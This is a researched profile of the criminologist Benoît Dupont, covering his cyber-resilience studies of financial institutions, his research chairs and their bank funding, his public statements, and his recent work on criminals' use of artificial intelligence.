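Dupont (2019), in *The cyber-resilience of financial institutions*, argued that attacks on financial institutions are inevitable and that their critical computer systems cannot be completely protected. He presented cyber-resilience as a complement to cybersecurity, which tries to keep attackers out. For example, a bank might block nearly every malicious email and still be unable to pay its customers' wages for a week after somebody opens one that gets through.

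In a working paper with the same title as his 2019 article, Dupont called cyber-resilience one of the most hyped concepts in cybersecurity and suggested that its vagueness might be part of the attraction. For the 2019 article, he reviewed eleven reports by accounting, insurance, software and other firms, and found twelve categories of recommended measures. The firms wrote mostly about preparing for an attack and responding to it, and less about adapting afterwards. This is a large omission, since adaptation is a third of Dupont's definition, but it is unsurprising because the companies sell insurance, software and crisis services.

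For *The tensions of cyber-resilience* (2023), Dupont and Shearing then worked with Marilyne Bernier, Dupont's colleague at the Université de Montréal, and the Dutch cybercrime researcher Rutger Leukfeldt. Between August 2018 and November 2020, the team interviewed 58 practitioners from 37 organisations, mostly financial institutions but also regulators and firms that respond to attacks. Of the interviewees, 32 were in Canada, 14 in France and the rest in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. The interviewers asked each of them to define cyber-resilience and then to recall the worst attack they had experienced, which made it harder to answer with slogans or famous cases. Three organisations also shared confidential documents, including ten post-incident reports.

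The Global Risk Institute in Financial Services and Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council funded the research. The institute also published *Withstanding Cyber-Attacks*, a report for the industry by Dupont, Shearing and Bernier. The *L'art de la résilience* page on Proposal Forge, a commercial website that tracks public funding, lists a grant of about $385,500 from the council to Dupont for a project on how security professionals manage the unpredictable. This is probably the grant acknowledged in the 2023 article, but the page has no grant number to confirm it.

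Dupont and colleagues found four tensions that made it hard for professionals to understand cyber-resilience and put it into practice. One was over what the term means. Some interviewees wanted systems that could withstand any shock, while others wanted a flexible organisation, and one thought it impossible to have both. Another interviewee compared his industry to aircraft engineers who had never agreed on a definition of mass.

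Another tension came from the attackers, who keep inventing new methods. In one case, malware infected an employee's laptop, a problem the organisation would normally have fixed remotely in a few hours. Forensic analysis then showed that the attackers had accessed large numbers of emails. The employee was the contact for several regulators and arranged travel for senior managers, so the emails exposed passport and credit card details. The organisation had to call in a crisis team. Because a small incident can turn into a large one, another organisation chose to delay some decisions until it understood more.

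There was also a conflict with the business itself, because spare systems and staff training cost money immediately and their benefits may not show for years. Several interviewees said that managers had approved large investments only after an attack on their own company or a competitor. The remaining tension was with regulators, whose demands differ between countries, and some of the institutions operate in more than fifty countries. Rules that require rapid disclosure can also force a company to announce the size of a breach before it knows the answer, then publicly correct itself a week later.

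The interviewees responded to these challenges by preparing people to improvise. Most institutions have "playbooks", lists of steps for each type of attack. One institution kept sixteen and reviewed them every quarter, and another spent almost a year writing a single one. But experienced staff warned against relying on playbooks when something unexpected happens. Dupont and colleagues compare a good response team to jazz musicians, who improvise from a shared structure while listening to each other.

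Outside contacts helped too. One banker estimated that non-profit information-sharing groups warned him three and a half weeks earlier than commercial services did. But these groups can't warn anyone about an attack that nobody has seen yet. Links between institutions can also create risks. In the Netherlands, several important institutions had hired the same company to protect them from denial-of-service attacks, so the regulator worried about what would happen if that company failed.

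Adaptation was the hardest part to observe. The post-incident reports listed lessons, but the researchers found it difficult to tell how far the organisations had acted on them. One interviewee regretted having no technology to search the past decisions recorded in such reports. Twenty years earlier, Dupont had worried about a similar loss of institutional memory caused by the retirement of Australian police commissioners.

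The sample was too small to compare countries, and the study did not measure whether institutions that improvised well recovered faster. The study relies largely on professionals' accounts of their own work, and people who handle crises for a living may overrate the human role in managing them. Their views on regulation are more persuasive where they go against the industry's usual preference. Most wanted broad principles that left them room to decide, but some said detailed rules could help. A bank that adds inconvenient security checks on its own may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and a rule that binds every bank removes that risk.

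## What posts does he hold now, and what does he say in public?

Since 2014 Dupont has built or led several organisations that bring researchers together with the companies and public bodies that deal with cybercrime. The first was SERENE-RISC, a Canadian network for getting cybersecurity research to people who could use it. He founded it that year with money from the federal Networks of Centres of Excellence programme and became its scientific director. He had probably left that post by February 2024, because his *Bio* of that month doesn't mention the network. In 2016 he exchanged his first Canada Research Chair for one in cybersecurity.

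He took on another chair in September 2018, the Research Chair in Cybercrime Prevention. The Université de Montréal started it with Desjardins, a large financial cooperative, and the National Bank of Canada, according to Innovations of the World's *Chaire de recherche en prévention de la cybercriminalité*. Dupont and his team develop applied research projects with the two companies, which also take students as interns. The chair supports an annual conference on the human factor in cybercrime and keeps a public database of prevention programmes from around the world, including data on how well they work. It also publishes briefing notes, such as Jasic and Dupont's *La sécurité de l'IA* (2024), on the security of artificial intelligence.

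The chair also launched a Cyber-criminology Clinic, where university students give free support and information to victims of online crime and their families. In October 2022 the clinic opened Fraude-Alerte, a website where people can report online fraud and ask for personal help. Québec's financial regulator announced a partnership with the clinic in *L'Autorité et la Clinique de cyber-criminologie de l'Université de Montréal* (2025) and now directs victims of financial fraud there. In the previous year, citizens contacted the regulator more than 1,300 times about fraudulent investment sites, and several had lost all their savings. The partnership suggests that the regulator trusts the clinic, but it doesn't show how many victims the clinic has helped or whether any got their money back.

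### Bank funding and independence

Banks have a stake in the findings of research on bank fraud. When a fraudster tricks a customer into sending money, the customer and the bank may each think the other should bear the loss. A study that traced losses to customers' carelessness would help the bank, while one that traced them to weak payment checks would help people who want banks to give refunds. A sponsor that helps develop the projects can also affect which of these studies is done, without interfering with the results.

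The published description of the chair mentions no safeguard against this, such as a guaranteed right to publish unwelcome findings or an outside committee to choose projects. The funding agreement may contain one, but the public record includes neither its terms nor a reply from Dupont on the question.

The Global Risk Institute funded two of Dupont's other works, both on cyber-resilience in finance, and printed a notice about his independence on each. In the working paper's notice, the institute calls him an independent contributor who is solely responsible for the content. The later report, written with Shearing and Bernier, has the same wording and still refers to "the author" and "he", although it has three authors. The notice looks like standard text, and it covers responsibility for what the papers say but not the choice of what to study.

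His published findings are better evidence. The 2023 interview study, which the institute also helped to fund, found that the industry's managers were often slow to pay for security. But the study was about how institutions protect themselves. Research on whether they do enough to protect or compensate customers would be a harder test.

### Partnerships since 2021

Dupont founded the Human-Centric Cybersecurity Partnership (HC2P) in 2021 and leads it as scientific director. It has a partnership grant from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), the federal funder that also supported his resilience interviews. Its first annual workshop took place on 21 October 2021, as the Carleton University computer scientist Sonia Chiasson reported in *HC2P research network launched* (2021). The partnership then had 34 researchers across Canada, along with partners from industry, government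 and non-profit organisations. They study whether people can use security and privacy tools, how to regulate those tools and how online threats affect society. Queen's University's *Human-Centric Cybersecurity Partnership (HC2P)* describes harms for the group to work on, from election interference and attacks on critical infrastructure to phishing emails.

In 2023 the Université de Montréal, Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal launched the Multidisciplinary Institute for Cybersecurity and Cyber Resilience (IMC2), with 44 professors and their research teams. Dupont is one of three deputy directors whom the board appointed at the start, according to HEC Montréal's *Launch of the Multidisciplinary Institute for Cybersecurity and Cyber Resilience (IMC2)*. He coordinates public policy, while the other two oversee research and education respectively. The institute does research,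 trains students and advises governments. Students at any of the three institutions can earn credits for cybersecurity courses at the others.

The institute began with $3 million a year in research funds, according to Polytechnique Montréal's announcement. In January 2024 Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, added a $1.3 million grant through Polytechnique's foundation. Polytechnique Montréal (2024) said it was the school's first donation of that size from Google.org.

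Dupont is also an observer, representing researchers, on the board of the Canadian Cyber Threat Exchange (CCTX), a non-profit organisation through which companies share information about attacks. The Council of Canadian Academies describes him as serving on the board, but his own *Bio* and Dunod both specify that he is an observer, which normally means he has no vote. He is also a member of the cybercrime advisory council of CATAAlliance, a Canadian technology industry association.

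### Which posts does he still hold?

Dupont's federal chair has had two names. It was still the "Canada Research Chair in Cybersecurity" in the 2023 announcement of the institute, but by February 2024 it was the "Canada Research Chair in Cyber-Resilience" in his *Bio*. The French pages of his website had the newer name that April, but the header of the English pages still had "Cybersecurity" in July 2026.

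The newer name is very probably correct. Senior Canada Research Chairs last seven years, so one that began in 2016 would have come up for renewal in 2023, shortly before the new title appeared. His present term would then run until about 2030.

The public record from late 2026 doesn't confirm all his posts. The latest dated evidence for most of them is from 2024.

| Post | Latest dated evidence |
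|---|---|
| Professor, Université de Montréal | April 2025, conference programme |
| Canada Research Chair in Cyber-Resilience | April 2024, French pages of his website |
| Research Chair in Cybercrime Prevention | Spring 2024, briefing note on AI security |
| Scientific director, HC2P | February 2024, *Bio* |
| Deputy director for public policy, IMC2 | January 2024 for the title, April 2025 for his affiliation |
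| Observer on the CCTX board | February 2024, *Bio* |

The programme is Obvia's *Colloque Cybersécurité* (2025), for a conference where Dupont spoke on 11 April 2025. Obvia is a Québec research group that studies the social effects of AI and digital technology. These sources contain no sign that he has given up a post in the table, but university pages often go years without an update, so this is weak evidence that he still holds them all.

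### Awards and expert panels

His earliest awards were for criminology in general. He won the Gabriel Tarde Prize, a French award, in 2004 and the Denis Carroll award for young researchers in 2005. In 2010 he won the Francopol Prize for perseverance and rigour in research and education to combat cybercrime. The Beccaria prize recognises contributions to theoretical and applied research in criminology.

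In September 2013 the Sûreté du Québec, the provincial police, gave him its silver medal for vigilance and loyalty. This is an unusual honour for someone who studies the police, and a sign of how closely he has worked with them. A year later he became one of the first members of the Royal Society of Canada's College of New Scholars, Artists and Scientists, which recognises people fairly early in their careers.

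Dupont has also served on two expert panels of the Council of Canadian Academies, a non-profit organisation that assesses evidence for policymakers. The panels produced *Policing Canada in the 21st Century* in November 2014 and *Vulnerable Connections* in March 2023. Each panel wrote its report jointly, so a particular conclusion may not be Dupont's. The council lists him as a member of its Scientific Advisory Committee.

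### Users, companies and the law

Dupont argued in the Hill Times, an Ottawa politics newspaper, on 5 May 2021 that blaming users for the harm they suffer online is shortsighted. His article, *Humans are not the weakest link of cybersecurity* (2021), disputes a common saying in the security industry. He called people the strongest asset of cybersecurity and wanted as much time and effort to go into understanding how culture, social life and psychology affect security as into developing new technology.

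This position is awkward for a company that would like to blame its customers for fraud, including the two that back his prevention chair. In practice, if a bank's real messages look like phishing emails, for instance, changing those messages will do more good than a course on spotting phishing.

In an undated SSHRC profile, Dupont says that making cyber-resilience a legal requirement would help Canadians trust that the businesses they depend on can withstand a crisis. His reason is that security measures help to predict and prevent about 90 per cent of risks, but the other 10 per cent are unpredictable and could bring down a whole organisation. These percentages can only be a rule of thumb, since nobody can count unforeseen risks.

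Such a law would also need a definition of resilience that inspectors could check organisations against, and the professionals Dupont interviewed for his 2023 study did not agree on one. According to SSHRC, his research is meant to provide measures of resilience that organisations can use to prepare for attacks. Until those measures exist, a legal requirement might mostly produce paperwork.

His most recent known public statement is a radio interview of about seven and a half minutes on 20 October 2026, during Canada's cybersecurity awareness month. He appeared on 98.5 Montréal as the spokesperson for "Ensemble contre la fraude" ("Together against fraud"), a campaign whose organisers are unclear from the public record. The station's *Comment se protéger contre la fraude?* (2026) introduces the interview with a Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre estimate that reported fraud alone cost at least $351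 million in the first six months of 2026.

In the passage the station published, Dupont says that people talk much more about the successes of crooks than about those of defence systems. He adds that telecommunications companies and financial institutions are working hard to improve their protection, and that the necessary collective effort is already under way.

He may well be right, but the loss figure can't show whether he is, because it doesn't include the frauds that the companies stopped. The station presented him as a cybercrime expert and campaign spokesperson, but didn't mention on its page that two financial institutions had helped to start one of his chairs. That information could have helped listeners judge his praise of the industry's efforts.

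### Artificial intelligence

Dupont has said fairly little about AI in public, mostly to specialists. One of his early contributions was *Cognitive assemblages*, a 2022 article with Valentine Crosset on how social media platforms use algorithms to moderate violent extremist content. The title comes from the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who uses the term for arrangements in which people and machines share the work of interpreting information.

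Crosset and Dupont argued that this kind of moderation is more improvised and more widely distributed than it appears. Changing combinations of people and software flag content or users as risky, using both older surveillance methods and newer tools. So if a platform wrongly removes a video, the fault may lie partly with the software that flagged it and partly with the people who chose what it should look for.

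He turned to criminals' use of AI in the 2024 briefing note, which he wrote with Layla Jasic, a doctoral student in criminology. Jasic and Dupont distinguished attacks that use AI as a tool from attacks on AI systems. They expected criminals to use AI mostly to amplify familiar crimes such as phishing, fraud and data theft, though they thought new kinds of crime were possible. A fraudster could use AI to write a different message for each victim, or to imitate a company director's voice and ask an employee to transfer money. They cited an estimate that personalised attacks are up to four times as likely to succeed as generic ones.

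Attackers can feed an AI system false data so that it makes mistakes, or try to extract information about its training data. To find advice on defending against these attacks, Jasic and Dupont compared seven sets of guidance from companies and public agencies, including Google, Microsoft and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They left out ethics and safety, such as discrimination by algorithms, because other researchers had already covered them well.

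Most of the guidance assumes that an organisation already has good general cybersecurity and can add measures for AI. This is reasonable for a bank but not much help to a small firm that has neither good security nor AI measures. Jasic and Dupont also complained that some of the recommendations were too vague. They wrote that it was still hard to know which AI crimes would become most common, so their expectation was cautious.

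In *La coévolution* (2025), a set of slides for a French research project on malicious software, Dupont treats AI as the latest step in a long process in which criminals and defenders adapt to each other. He says cybercriminals tend to look for the least effort, although people credit them with constant innovation. They often take their methods from the security world, and one of his examples is EternalBlue, a US National Security Agency attack tool that later became public.

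His evidence on AI came from a monitoring service that collects about three million posts and messages a day from criminal forums, Telegram channels, underground markets and other sites. A generative AI tool extracted and translated the material. In a sample of 47 items, the most common theme was AI models sold specifically to criminals, at 19 per cent. General curiosity and attempts to get round the safeguards of mainstream models each made up 12 per cent. Another 8 per cent concerned the harm AI was doing to the criminals' own community, for example through spam. The 19 per cent is only nine items, so a few more could have changed the order.

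Dupont appears to have enlarged the evidence since then. The undated announcement of his talk *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* describes an analysis of more than 160 forum conversations about how hackers perceive and exploit AI, and what doubts they have.

Other researchers have found similar doubts. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, users grew more sceptical about AI's abilities as they experimented with it, especially for coding. Some also complained that AI-generated replies defeated the purpose of a forum, which is close to the harm Dupont recorded. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the forum Dread, found that people often discussed AI when acquiring tools and skills. But AI came up only 8 times in more than 1,000 events at the stages where fraudsters carry out the fraud and extract the money.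 The study only partly supports the common claim that AI makes cybercrime easier for everyone.

These results fit the expectation that AI would mostly strengthen existing crimes. But forum posts are an imperfect guide to what criminals do, because someone who has found a profitable way to fake voices has good reason not to tell competitors.

In his 2025 slides, Dupont also raised the possibility of a criminal ecosystem in which AI systems act with some autonomy alongside people. He posed this as a question for researchers and police and did not predict whether or when it would happen.
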